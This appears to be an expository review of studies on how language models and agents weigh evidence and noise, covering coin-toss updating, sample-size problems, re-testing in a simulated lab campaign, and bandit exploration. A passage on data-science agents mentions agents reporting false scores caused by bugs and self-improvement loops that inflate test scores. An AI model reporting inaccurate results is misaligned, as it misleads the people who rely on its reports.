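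Qwen3.8-27B fits the re-reading explanation less well, because the artificial shift lasted at least as long as the effect of a real record. This might be because three quarters of the model's layers pass along a running internal state instead of looking back at the earlier text. But it is the only model of this design in which the researchers altered activations, and it is also newer than the others, so the cause isn't clear. The experiments make re-reading a good explanation for the 8-billion-parameter models, but they don't identify the mechanism inside any of them.

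### Writing out the counts

If models lose the count because they don't store it, writing it down should help. Li and colleagues let Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-122B reason before answering the next-toss question. When they answered directly, a record of 64 tosses was worth 17 to 30 observations and a summary was worth 16 to 107. After reasoning, both were worth 58 to 67, and 16 tosses were worth 15 or 16.

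In its reasoning text, the model added the old and new counts together in 94 to 99% of cases with new tosses and calculated one proportion from the total, which automatically gave the old evidence the right weight. Every summary contained the count, but the models often misused it when they answered directly. So a ledger of readings, which some agents receive, may not help much unless the agent also calculates with it.

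The models were weakest at counting. The final answer matched the true total in 94 to 99% of cases after a summary of 64 tosses, but in only 64 to 79% after a record. The answer usually matched the model's written count, even when that count was wrong. In one example, Qwen3-32B counted 26 heads in a record that had 27, and answered 41% instead of 42%. Miscounting one toss in 64 does little harm, and much less than treating 64 tosses as 9.

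After new tosses, the median answer also took between two and three times as many tokens with a record as with a summary. With the record, it took 1,926 tokens in Qwen3.8-27B and 11,149 in Qwen3.5-122B. Ordinary code could count the tosses with almost no computation.

Three proprietary models did better than most of the open ones:

| Model | Reasoning | 64 tosses as a record | 64 tosses as a summary |
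|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | off | 67 to 72 | 39 to 49 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | off, but used on 5% of prompts | 58 to 59 | 59 to 64 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | lowest setting, used on 98% of prompts | 66 | 66 |

Claude Opus 5.5's reasoning cannot be switched off, but it was brief, with a median of 156 tokens. GPT-6 Sol gave summaries too little weight. In the earlier example, if a belief based on 32 heads in 64 tosses were worth only 39 observations, 12 heads in the next 16 tosses would move it to 57% instead of 55%, so the error is small in practice. Li and colleagues could see only these models' replies, so they can't say whether GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon weigh evidence well in a single step or do some hidden calculation first.

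The open models' direct answers don't show that current agents generally misjudge how much evidence they have, because many agents reason before they act, and the models that reasoned here were close to correct. But the task was about as easy as such tasks get. The coin's bias never changed, every toss was equally informative, and all the tosses were together in a short prompt. In other tasks, an agent may first have to work out which readings measure the same thing and which are copies.

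Reasoning also helped much less when a source stated the probability of heads without saying how many tosses it was based on. These prompts described the source as accurate either 95% or 55% of the time. Bayes' rule gives no single answer here, because the answer depends on what an inaccurate source would report. After new tosses arrived, Qwen3.8-27B most often ignored the source and used only the tosses. Qwen3-32B most often calculated the probability that the source was right. Qwen3.5-122B either ignored the source or blended the source's figure with the tosses, about equally often. Agents often get evidence like this, such as a web page that gives a compound's yield but not the number of measurements.

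### Sample-size problems written for people

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models sixteen psychology questions. Three were problems that psychologists use to study sample-size neglect in people, including the hospital problem, in which the smaller hospital has more days with an unusual share of boys among its births.

Another problem involved two post offices that record the heights of 18-year-old men, 25 a day at one and 100 a day at the other. The national average is 5 feet 9 inches, and the question is which office, if either, should have more days with an average of at least 6 feet. In the third, one urn holds 10 beads and another holds 100, with the same mix of red and green. A person draws 9 beads from the small urn or 15 from the large one, putting each bead back before the next draw, and tries to guess the majority colour. Fifteen draws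 are better than nine whatever the size of the urn. If 60% of the beads are red, the majority colour in the sample matches the urn's 79% of the time with 15 draws and 73% with 9.

Bini and colleagues asked each model each question 100 times. The table gives the share of correct answers for the most capable model they tested from each company.

| Problem | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
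|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Post offices | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Urns | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones would probably do better, since the larger and newer models in this group already did. Of the ten questions about beliefs, which also covered errors such as neglecting base rates, Gemini 1.5 Pro was mostly right on all ten, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash on five and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro on two.

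A correct answer to one of these problems is weak evidence that a model weighs samples correctly. The hospital problem has been in print since the 1970s, so a model may have learned the answer. GPT-4 always solved it but always got the urn problem wrong, although both depend on larger samples being more reliable. All three problems require only picking the more reliable or more variable sample, not estimating the size of the difference, so a model could get them all right and still treat 64 tosses as if they were 9.

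The scoring of the post office problem favors the textbook principle over a careful calculation. Men's heights have a standard deviation of about 3 inches, so the daily average of 25 men has a standard deviation of about 0.6 inches. An average of 6 feet would be five standard deviations above the mean, which should happen less than once in three million days. Over a single year, both offices would almost certainly record no such days. The scoring is technically right because the expected number is higher for the smaller office, but a model that predicted no difference would be nearly right in practice.

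### When nobody asks about sample size

Agents usually have to notice that one sample is larger than another while working on a different task, without being asked to compare them. Two studies come closer to this situation.

In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick a teammate from one of two groups of animals. The models read 26 statements about members of the larger group and 13 about members of the smaller one, of which 18 and 9 were favourable, or 69% for each group. In a similar task, models chose which of two companies to invest in after reading 24 statements about one and 12 about the other. Two thirds of the statements about each company were favourable.

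On average, nine models chose the smaller group 15% of the time, compared with 46% for people, and the company with fewer statements 31% of the time, compared with 40% for people. About 100 people did each task. GPT-5.2, the newest model in the study, chose the smaller group 12% of the time and the company with fewer statements 43% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced but did not eliminate the difference from people.

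Mai and colleagues then ran three controls on four of the models. The table shows how often each model chose a given option, with the animal task first and the company task second.

| Model | Equal numbers and equal shares: chose the group or company that originally had fewer statements | More statements but a lower favourable share: chose the smaller one | Roughly equal numbers but different shares: chose the worse one |
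|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37%, 43% | 22%, 35% | 30%, 44% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41%, 43% | 31%, 41% | 29%, 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52%, 64% | 28%, 57% | 20%, 54% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48%, 46% | 35%, 40% | 39%, 32% |

When the numbers were equal, the models split fairly evenly between the options in most cases, so the names and particular statements were not the main reason for their preference in the main test. When the numbers were about the same but the shares of favourable statements differed, the models usually chose the option with the higher share. But when the larger group or company had a slightly lower share, they still chose it in seven of the eight cases.

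Mai and colleagues regard this as an illusion, in which a model sees a link between being mentioned often and being good. The models' explanations partly support this view, since many treated a larger number of favourable statements as a sign of a better group. But Bayes' rule can favour the larger group too. With the same uniform prior as in the coin tests, a reader would estimate the favourable share at 19/28, or 67.9%, for the larger group and 10/15, or 66.7%, for the smaller one. Both groups have the same share of favourable statements, but the larger group has more statements in total, so its estimate should stay further from 50%. A reader who had to pick the better group would therefore always pick the larger one.

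The control in which the larger group had a lower share of favourable statements doesn't resolve the question either. In the animal task, the larger group had 16 favourable statements out of 24 (66.7%) and the smaller group had 9 out of 13 (69.2%). With a uniform prior, which is worth two observations, the smaller group is ahead by about one percentage point. With a prior centred on 50% and worth six or more observations, the larger group is ahead. The models may therefore have been counting the larger group's favourable statements or allowing appropriately for its larger sample.

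Testing groups with mostly unfavourable statements would distinguish these explanations. If 8 of 24 statements about one group and 4 of 12 about the other were favourable, a model that counts favourable statements would choose the larger group. A model that uses Bayes' rule with a uniform prior would choose the smaller group, because there is less evidence that it is bad.

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, varied the sample size and kept everything else the same. They described a made-up experiment to GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B. In the experiment, people could accept or reject bets on a fair coin that would win them $6 or lose them between $2 and $7. In some prompts, the people were averse to losses, and most rejected a bet to win $6 or lose $5. In others, the people sought gains, and most accepted a bet to win $6 or lose $6. Each prompt said the experiment was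 either "very large (10,583 people)" or "very small (43 people)". The model then decided which bets it would accept itself.

The table shows the average loss aversion in the models' own choices. A value of 1 means losses and gains count equally, and 1.5 means losses count one and a half times as much as gains. Each figure comes from 100 separate sessions.

| Model | People described | 10,583 people | 43 people |
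|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | averse to losses | 1.257 | 1.218 |
| GPT-4o | seeking gains | 1.072 | 1.072 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | averse to losses | 1.742 | 1.742 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | seeking gains | 0.940 | 0.929 |

The models copied the people they read about, and the size of the experiment had no significant effect on how much they copied (p = 0.50) or on how strongly they copied one kind of behaviour compared with the other (p = 0.75). The prompts made the difference in size clear. They labelled the experiments as very large and very small, and the large one had almost 250 times as many people.

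Even so, it is hard to say how much the sample size should have mattered. The models were choosing for themselves, and nothing requires them to share other people's attitudes to losses, however many people took part. Some of the results are also clear with only 43 people. If 80% of them accept a bet, that is about four standard errors above an even split, so a larger sample would add little to the conclusion that most people accept it. The smaller sample leaves more doubt in the loss-averse version, where 60% rejected the bet to win $6 or lose $5. That is only 1.3 standard errors from an even split with 43 people, but about 21 with 10,583. GPT-4o's loss aversion was only slightly lower with the smaller sample, and Qwen2.5-72B's was identical.

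No model has taken both the textbook problems and Li and colleagues' test, so nobody has checked directly whether models that do well on one also do well on the other. The trends with model size suggest that they may not. Larger models gave more correct answers to Bini and colleagues' questions about beliefs. But among the open models that Li and colleagues tested without reasoning, those with hundreds of billions of parameters were no better than those with 8 billion at judging how much evidence 64 tosses provide.

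## Agents that choose which measurements to repeat

The tests so far measured what a model believes after it is given evidence, but an agent also decides which evidence to collect. If a promising compound had an unusually lucky reading, a repeat measurement will probably be more ordinary. The agent won't get that correction if it measures something new instead.

Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, measured how agents choose which measurements to repeat. They built Wellocate, a simulated laboratory campaign in which the researchers know the true value of every candidate, and ran five language models in it. The agents act in a loop, but they have no tools for calculation and no memory beyond the history of orders and readings in each prompt.

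### The simulated campaign

A candidate is a string of four letters from a 20-letter alphabet, like a stretch of protein where each of four positions can hold any of 20 amino acids. There are 160,000 candidates, and the best has a true value of 8.76. Only the top 7% are viable, and the software rejects orders for the rest.

A campaign has 15 rounds with four measurement slots each. The agent starts with one middling viable candidate whose value it knows. For each slot, it orders a measurement of either a new candidate or one it has already measured. If it names a candidate that isn't viable, it gets up to three more tries before it loses the slot. About 15% of valid orders fail at random and use up their slots. The rest return the true value plus noise with a standard deviation of 7.3% of that value, so about two thirds of the readings of a candidate worth 8 fall between 7.4 and 8.6. At the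 end, the agent nominates one candidate, and its score is that candidate's true value.

Karim and Keon used three landscapes, or tables of true values. One is synthetic, and the other two come from experiments that set out to measure every variant at four positions in each of the proteins GB1 and PhoQ. Karim and Keon scrambled the amino-acid names in these two because models may have memorized the published results. Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, named the best variant in the first round of 11 out of 20 campaigns when GB1 kept its real amino-acid names.

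The main measure is the re-testing share, the fraction of used slots that an agent spends on candidates it has already ordered. Karim and Keon ran simple scripts on the same task to judge whether a share is too high or too low. One script, the guessing rule, re-tests its current best candidate a fixed number of times each round and fills the other slots with untried candidates that differ from it by one letter. A second script, the model-guided rule, estimates how much each letter contributes and uses those estimates to choose new candidates. It re-tests one leading candidate each round and its four best in the last three rounds.

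### Too many repeats and too few

An agent can end with a poor candidate because it never measured a good one, or because it measured a good one and nominated another. Karim and Keon separate the two:

exploration loss = best true value in the landscape − best true value among the candidates measured

selection loss = best true value among the candidates measured − true value of the nominee

The two losses add up to the agent's whole shortfall. The table gives the averages on the synthetic landscape.

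| Agent or script | Re-testing share | Exploration loss | Selection loss | True value of nominee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 1.04 | 0.02 | 7.70 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 0.94 | 0.06 | 7.76 |
| Opus 4.7 | 75% | 1.02 | 0.12 | 7.62 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 0.93 | 0.16 | 7.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 0.70 | 0.38 | 7.69 |
| Guessing rule | 24% | 0.67 | 0.23 | 7.87 |

The model-guided rule re-tested 38% of the time and reached 7.93. Three of the models re-tested far more than either script. They measured very few candidates but chose almost perfectly among them. Gemini 3.1 Pro explored about as well as the guessing rule but lost more when choosing which candidate to nominate. In 78% of its campaigns it nominated a candidate it had measured only once, compared with 2% for the guessing rule.

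The guessing rule has a small unfair advantage because Karim and Keon chose its number of repeats after seeing which number worked best. With no repeats, it reaches only 7.71, about the same as most of the models.

On the two proteins, the best scripts hardly re-tested at all.

| Agent or script | GB1: re-testing share | GB1: nominee | PhoQ: re-testing share | PhoQ: nominee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
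| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 1.12 | 64% | 2.13 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 96% | 0.84 | 90% | 0.83 |
| Opus 4.7 | 63% | 4.78 | 63% | 1.89 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19% | 6.36 | 24% | 2.37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 4.90 | 15% | 1.72 |
| Guessing rule | 1% | 6.09 | 1% | 2.05 |

GPT-6.1 Sol's lead over the guessing rule is uncertain. On GB1, for example, it nominated the same candidate in 12 of its 30 campaigns, so those campaigns are hardly independent evidence of skill.

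Repeats help less on the proteins because the best candidates are further apart relative to the noise. The ten best candidates span 0.32 standard deviations of measurement noise on the synthetic landscape, 2.95 on GB1 and 6.80 on PhoQ, so a single reading seldom puts the leading proteins in the wrong order. The guessing rule starts to benefit from repeats only when the noise is about four times as large on PhoQ and about eight times as large on GB1. An agent therefore has to compare the noise with the differences it is trying to detect when deciding how much to re-test, rather than re-test a fixed share.

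### Why the lucky reading wins

Choosing the highest reading favours candidates with positive errors, and the effect grows with the number of candidates. Suppose an agent measures 40 candidates once each, and every one has a true value of 7.5. With noise of 7.3%, the standard deviation of a reading is 0.55. The highest of 40 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning reading will be about

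7.5 + 2.16 × 0.55 = 8.7

which is close to the best value in the whole landscape, although every candidate is mediocre.

If a forty-first candidate really is better, with a true value of 8.2, it has the highest reading only about 23% of the time. It has to beat the highest of 40 other readings, and its own is as likely to be too low as too high. Averaging four readings of each candidate halves the noise and raises the best candidate's chance of coming first to about 63%. But that would take 164 readings, and the agent has 60 slots. Re-testing only the leaders takes far fewer.

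When every candidate has one reading, averaging with a prior, as in the compound example earlier, hardly helps because it pulls all the estimates towards the middle by about the same proportion and leaves their order almost unchanged. The highest reading is then a reasonable choice, and the mistake was collecting only one reading per candidate. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results fit this description, with a selection loss of 0.38, almost the same as the 0.36 of the guessing rule with no repeats. Karim and Keon also chose again from its existing readings, using a rule that pulls averages based on few readings towards the campaign's overall average, and the nominee improved by only 0.004.

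Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely ordered the repeat measurements that would have exposed a lucky reading. This doesn't establish that it believed those readings more than it should have, because nobody measured its beliefs. An agent that doubted its leading candidate could have placed the same orders if it valued new candidates more.

### Why three models kept repeating themselves

Caution about noise explains only part of the heavy re-testing. When Karim and Keon removed the noise without telling the models, Opus 4.7 still spent 51% of its slots on repeats, Gemini 2.5 Flash 82% and DeepSeek V3.1 90%, even though the repeats returned exactly the same numbers as before.

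The models repeat measurements more often when told that readings are noisy. In a separate one-round test, repeats made up 24%, 45% and 56% of the three models' measurements (in the same order) when they were told in the prompt that readings were exact, and 62%, 95% and 94% when told that readings were noisy. Some of the repetition is therefore a sensible reaction to noise, and the rest is a habit unrelated to it.

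Karim and Keon tried three aids on the synthetic landscape. The first was a ledger that listed each measured candidate with its number of readings, their mean and the mean's standard error (the typical error left after averaging). The second was a note on how the landscape was built and where viable candidates cluster. The third, called the Menu, listed ten untried candidates that each differed by one letter from one of the agent's three best. A simple model fitted to the agent's readings ranked these candidates. The table shows the change in re-testing share, in percentage points.

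| Model | Ledger | Landscape note | Menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | +4.4 | −4.7 | −18.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.9 | −0.5 | −26.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +0.8 | +1.5 | −31.4 |

In a larger study with five versions of the prompt, Karim and Keon also replaced the line-by-line history with a ledger of the count, mean and standard error for each candidate. The ledger had little effect, raising re-testing slightly in all three models, which suggests that losing track of their readings wasn't why these models re-tested. But they already chose well among their measured candidates, so they had little need of a ledger. Karim and Keon didn't try it on Gemini 3.1 Pro. It might help an agent that overlooks how few readings it has, though Gemini 3.1 Pro's ledger would have shown a count of one for most candidates.

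Karim and Keon conclude from the Menu's success that the models ran short of new candidates worth trying. The software rejected 72% of the new names the models proposed. The risk of losing slots to rejections wasn't the main reason they repeated measurements, because they still spent at least 75% of their slots on repeats when rejections didn't use up slots. The Menu could also work partly as a hint, since a list of untried candidates suggests that the agent should try them.

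On GB1, the Menu raised the true value of Gemini 2.5 Flash's and DeepSeek V3.1's nominees by more than three units, a large gain. Without it, Gemini tested an average of 3.9 different candidates in a 60-slot campaign, and DeepSeek tested 2.4.

The Menu helped much less on the synthetic landscape, because agents using it chose less well among the candidates they had measured. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best value measured rose by 0.17, but the selection loss rose by 0.13. For DeepSeek V3.1, the increases were 0.08 and 0.10, which roughly cancel out. When a simple rule chose from the agents' own readings, the Menu improved the final choice for Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These two agents may combine readings less well when they have more candidates with fewer readings each, a weakness that constant re-testing had hidden.

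Turning on reasoning didn't fix the problem either. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash re-tested 7 to 12 points less, but their nominees got worse by 0.10 to 0.26, mainly because the models found worse candidates to choose from. Explaining that averaging reduces error made Opus 4.7 re-test more, from 75% to 82% of slots. DeepSeek V3.1 seemed to improve when the prompt stated a rule for choosing the winner, but the improvement fell from 0.070 to 0.008 when Karim and Keon repeated the comparison on 120 new campaigns.

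### Repeats in the final round

If single readings cause Gemini 3.1 Pro's selection loss, retesting its top candidates before the final choice should reduce it. Karim and Keon checked this without running the model again. They rebuilt each of the model's synthetic campaigns from the logs, replaced the last four orders with repeats of the three candidates that had the highest averages, and applied the fixed selection rule. The nominee's true value rose by 0.088 (95% interval 0.011 to 0.171), which recovered 23% of the selection loss. Replacing the last two rounds recovered 27%.

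The gain is small because the agent ends a campaign with dozens of candidates measured only once, and four more readings are too few to check many of them. Karim and Keon infer that re-testing has to happen throughout the campaign. The model-guided script re-tests throughout and does well, but they haven't shown that Gemini 3.1 Pro would improve if it did the same.

A real laboratory might also have good reasons to re-test more than these scripts do, because new variants usually cost more than repeats and only a repeat would reveal that readings have drifted. Wellocate includes neither the cost difference nor the drift. Only one of the five models, GPT-6.1 Sol, dates from the second half of 2026. An agent with a code tool could also calculate which repeats are worth running.

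### Beliefs during chemical optimisation

Wellocate records what agents measure but not what they believe between measurements. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) also tried to track beliefs, asking whether models give too much weight to their priors or to new data. They gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, seven search problems, such as finding the best ingredients for a chemical reaction. Each campaign had ten rounds and a total of 30 to 100 experiments.

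The researchers estimated each agent's beliefs in two ways. They had a second language model read the agent's reasoning and estimate how likely the agent thought each ingredient was to belong to the best combination. They also inferred beliefs from how often each ingredient appeared in the agent's next batch of experiments. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.76, although the reasoning given to the second model partly revealed which experiments the agent was about to choose.

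One of their tests checks the martingale property, as Falck and colleagues did with coins. If an agent overreacts, its high beliefs tend to fall at the next update and its low ones tend to rise, as later results correct the excess. The other test compares how far beliefs move with how much uncertainty they remove. For a belief spread over several options,

movement = sum of the squared changes in the probabilities

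uncertainty = 1 − sum of the squared probabilities

For a Bayesian agent, the average movement equals the average fall in uncertainty. Suppose an agent assigns two solvents a probability of 50% each, then changes these to 80% and 20% after a result. The movement is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, and uncertainty also falls by 0.18, from 0.50 to 0.32. If the next result returns both probabilities to 50%, the total movement is 0.36, but uncertainty is back at 0.50. Any agent may do this occasionally, but one that does it regularly is reacting too strongly to new results.

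Both tests are biased when researchers measure beliefs imprecisely. If the second model misreads a steady 50% belief as 60% in one round and reads it correctly in the next, the agent's belief seems to have changed. Akke and colleagues corrected for this and checked the correction on a simulated agent that followed Bayes' rule exactly. Without the correction, the agent wrongly appeared to overreact on both tests.

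After the correction, all five models still overreacted on every problem where the researchers could measure beliefs. At the first update, the results replaced most of what the model had believed from general knowledge, and beliefs moved about three times as far as at later updates. Replacing the chemical names with neutral labels, or the whole problem with unrelated words, didn't change the pattern.

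This is the most direct evidence of overreaction in agents that choose their own experiments, but it has two weaknesses. First, an agent that tries different ingredients each round will seem to change its beliefs when it is only exploring, and 92% of the reasoning mentioned exploration. Second, the results came from a lookup table, so measuring a combination again would have returned the same value. The agents may have read too much into a few combinations, but the study doesn't show how they would treat a lucky measurement that a repeat could correct.

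Akke and colleagues also found that the agents kept choosing combinations close to those in their history, much as some of the Wellocate agents did. Telling them to explore made no difference. When the researchers removed the raw history and gave agents access to the data only through a statistical tool, the agents chose more uncertain combinations, but their overall results didn't consistently improve.

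### Keeping a change after one run

Machine-learning agents often work in a similar loop. They change some code, train a model, and keep the change if the score improves. The score depends partly on the random seed, a number that determines random choices such as the network's initial weights, so a useless change can look like an improvement.

One run of each version is enough when the improvement is large compared with the noise between runs. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) measured this noise in a small language model's training, using 26 five-minute runs. Changing the network's depth improved the score by about nine times the standard deviation between seeds, and changing the batch size improved it by about three times. If an agent runs the old and new code once each, the new code scores better 98% of the time when the true improvement is three standard deviations, 76% of the time when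 it is one, and half the time when the change has no effect.

Many improvements are small. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) used a language model to evolve strong existing learning algorithms for simulated robots, and six of its nine gains were smaller than the combined spread between seeds. *Who Moved the Frontier?* cites a study that ran unchanged code 693 times. The study estimated that testing each change on one seed, and accepting it only if the gain reached a set minimum, would still accept about one in seven useless changes.

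A noisy score gain deserves less confidence later in a project, because helpful changes become rarer. In *Rehearse*, Ji and Ding (2026) examined public logs of agents improving machine-learning code and found that the share of changes that helped fell from 70% in the first two rounds to 43% from the sixth round on. Suppose that each helpful change improves the score by one standard deviation of noise and the others do nothing. If an agent keeps whatever scores better in one run, about 78% of the changes it keeps will be helpful at first, but only about 53% later.

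Selection can also make a harmful change look like an improvement. Suppose a change lowers accuracy by 5 points and the noise in the measured difference has a standard deviation of 5 points. The change will look like an improvement 16% of the time, with an average apparent gain of 2.6 points in those cases. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured how selection inflates scores when small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. In each round the model proposed four versions, and ordinary code kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of test questions. The final score on those questions exceeded accuracy on 600 unseen questions by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. On one task with a 16-question set, the score on that set rose by 12.5 points while accuracy on the unseen questions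 fell slightly.

Bayes' rule gives a stricter standard for accepting a change. If proposals have a mean effect of μ and a standard deviation of s, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of e, independent for each proposal, the measured gain should exceed

threshold = −μ × e² / s²

If the average proposal lowers accuracy by 2 points, with s = 2 and e = 4, a change is more likely to help than to hurt only if its measured gain is more than 8 points.

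Hu and Tang tested a rule of this kind, and over whole runs it did no better than keeping any version that scored higher. One possible reason is that the loop reused its test questions. Once a version has won by luck, its inflated score makes it hard to replace, which already acts as a threshold. Separate questions were more useful for reporting progress. Scoring the first and latest versions on 64 questions the loop had never used reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points.

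Lucky scores also seem to hurt agents that train models for data-science competitions. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that chose their own validation data and reported their own scores with agents whose solutions were all scored on the same hidden data. Agents scored on the hidden data ranked 13.0 percentile points higher among competitors after 24 hours and 18.4 points higher after 72. The other agents stopped improving after the first day. The paper attributes this more to lucky splits of the data than to memorisation, because agents kept improving when every solution was scored on the same data. But hiding the data also stopped agents from reporting false scores caused by bugs, so the gain doesn't come only from reducing noise.

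In these loops, software often decides what to keep. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) tests the agents' own judgement more directly by comparing what they concluded from each experiment with the actual result. When agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, only 16% of the results they read as improvements beat the best so far, but they built on 91% of the results they read that way. In hardware design, 29% of the results read as improvements were real, and agents built on 52%. The hardware design agents were just as likely to build on results they had read as failures, so how they read a result had little effect on what they did next.

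Noise may explain some of these false improvements, but agents can also compare a result with the wrong baseline, and the hardware agents were scored by a hidden grader. None of these studies isolates the simplest case, in which an agent accepts a change after one lucky run that it could have repeated. The studies also don't test whether an agent accepts a bug fix after an unreliable test passes once.

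The software that runs an agent can require it to repeat measurements. The framework in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) first runs a fixed baseline with several seeds to measure the noise. It then reruns the agent's best result on fresh seeds, reports the average in place of the original score, and credits an improvement only if it exceeds the noise by a set margin. This guards against choosing a result that scored well by chance, whether or not the agent accounts for this risk.

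### Separating a high reading from a large number of readings

None of these experiments with language model agents varied how extreme a reading was separately from how many readings supported it. Karim and Keon came closest with a test in which 2% of readings were three times their normal value. They ran it only on scripts and on a small policy trained by reinforcement learning. The trained policy re-tested about 9% of the time both with and without these spikes, but adding them cut its lead over choosing untried candidates at random from 0.40 to 0.09.

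The same test with a language model would show whether it re-tests an implausible result, but not how it weighs the height of readings against their number. To measure that, researchers could have the tool return results for pairs of compounds whose readings justify almost the same estimate. In the earlier example with compound yields, one reading of about 108 and nine readings averaging 88 form such a pair. An agent that consistently nominated the compound with the single reading would be giving too much weight to the extreme reading or too little to the number of readings. Researchers could tell which by varying the single reading while keeping the nine fixed, and then varying the number of readings while keeping their average fixed.

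## Agents that learn from lucky and unlucky outcomes

In Wellocate, only the final nominee counted, so a poor measurement only used up a slot. Many agents instead have to learn while doing tasks that count. An agent that sends each task to one of two tools finds out how reliable a tool is only by using it, and each use of the worse tool makes that task more likely to fail. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. The player faces several machines with unknown odds, and each pull gives both a payout and some information.

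An agent sees results only for the option it chooses, so an unlucky result can go uncorrected. Suppose one option works 60% of the time and the other 50%, and an agent tries each once. There is a 20% chance (0.4 × 0.5) that the better option fails and the worse one succeeds. If the agent then always picks the option with the higher average so far (the greedy rule), it will never try the better option again. That option's average stays at zero, and the worse option's average can't fall to zero after one success. A lucky success usually does less harm, because the agent keeps using that option and soon sees how it normally performs.

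The upper-confidence rule avoids this trap. At each step it picks the option with the highest index:

index = mean + √(2 ln t / n)

Here the mean is the option's average result so far, n is the number of times the agent has tried it, and t is the total number of trials across all options. After ten trials, an option that averages 0.5 over 2 trials scores 0.5 + 1.52 = 2.02. An option that averages 0.75 over 8 trials scores 0.75 + 0.76 = 1.51, so the rule picks the less-tried option despite its lower average.

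The second term is a bonus for having little evidence. If results lie between 0 and 1, the chance that an option's true average is above its index is at most 1/t⁴, or 1 in 10,000 after ten trials. The index is therefore a very optimistic estimate, and it stays high until the agent has tried the option enough to show that its average is lower. With the unlucky start described above, an agent following the rule would return to the better option after six trials in total, even if the worse one had succeeded all five times.

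### From GPT-4 to newer models

Language models did poorly in the first careful tests on bandit problems. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 choose repeatedly among five buttons. The best button gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. In more than 60% of its 500-round runs with a basic prompt, GPT-4 stopped choosing the best button early on and never returned to it, much like the greedy rule. The only setup that worked well combined GPT-4 with a hint to explore, written reasoning, and a table showing how often each button had been chosen and its average reward. The same setup failed when GPT-4 was given the raw history instead of the table.

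Some newer models do well when the options have meaningless names. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) gave three models a summary of past results and a choice of three options with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25. It measured regret, the reward a model missed by not always choosing the best option, on a scale where 1 means always choosing the worst. With random strings as names, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen3-32B had a regret of 0.15 to 0.16, about the same as the upper-confidence rule. OLMo-3.1-32B did worse, at 0.29 to 0.47.

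Gemini and Qwen scored well when the options had random names, but not when the names were misleading. When the best and worst options swapped names, so that for example the worst was called "Highest", regret rose to as much as 0.56 for Gemini and 0.90 for Qwen. This failure is more striking because the rewards in these runs had no noise, so the models could have found the best option by trying each one once. But the lack of noise also means that the good scores with random names are little evidence of how these models handle luck.

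### Choosing between two peers

Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, directly tested how models handle noisy results. In each round, a model assigned an arithmetic question to peer A, which answered correctly 60% of the time, or peer B, which answered correctly 50% of the time. The prompt listed how often the model had asked each peer and how often that peer had been right. It also included a warning that a peer with very few attempts might be "underexplored". Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 each did 30 runs of 50 rounds.

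All three models tended to give nearly all the questions to one peer, which in many runs was the worse one. The upper-confidence rule mostly favoured peer A but kept checking peer B. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other two models in several versions of the task, but it also often settled on one peer with little testing.

A model can settle on the worse peer without judging badly, because 50 rounds are too few to reliably tell a 60% success rate from a 50% one. If a model split the questions equally, peer A would finish ahead only about 72% of the time. The models also polarised when both peers were right half the time, but sticking with one did no harm in that case. The prompt was about which peer should get the current question and didn't include the number of questions to come. For a single question, the best choice is the peer with the higher estimated success rate, because exploring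 only helps with later questions.

Qwen2.5-7B often gave nearly every question to peer A, even when A was right only 10% of the time and B was right 50% of the time. A model that keeps using such an unreliable peer is hardly reacting to outcomes at all, though Choi and colleagues call this severe overreaction to early outcomes. A habit of picking the first name on the list would produce the same pattern.

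In a follow-up with success rates of 60% and 40%, Choi and colleagues gave the Qwen model different kinds of help. The table shows how often it chose the worse peer in most of the last ten rounds.

| Help given | Runs that ended on the worse peer |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| The upper-confidence formula in the prompt | 23.3% |
| Scores from an external calculator | 0% |

Without help, the model did no better than it would have by picking a peer at random at the start and keeping it, but when it was shown the scores, it chose as well as the rule did.

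### Whether models defend their first choice

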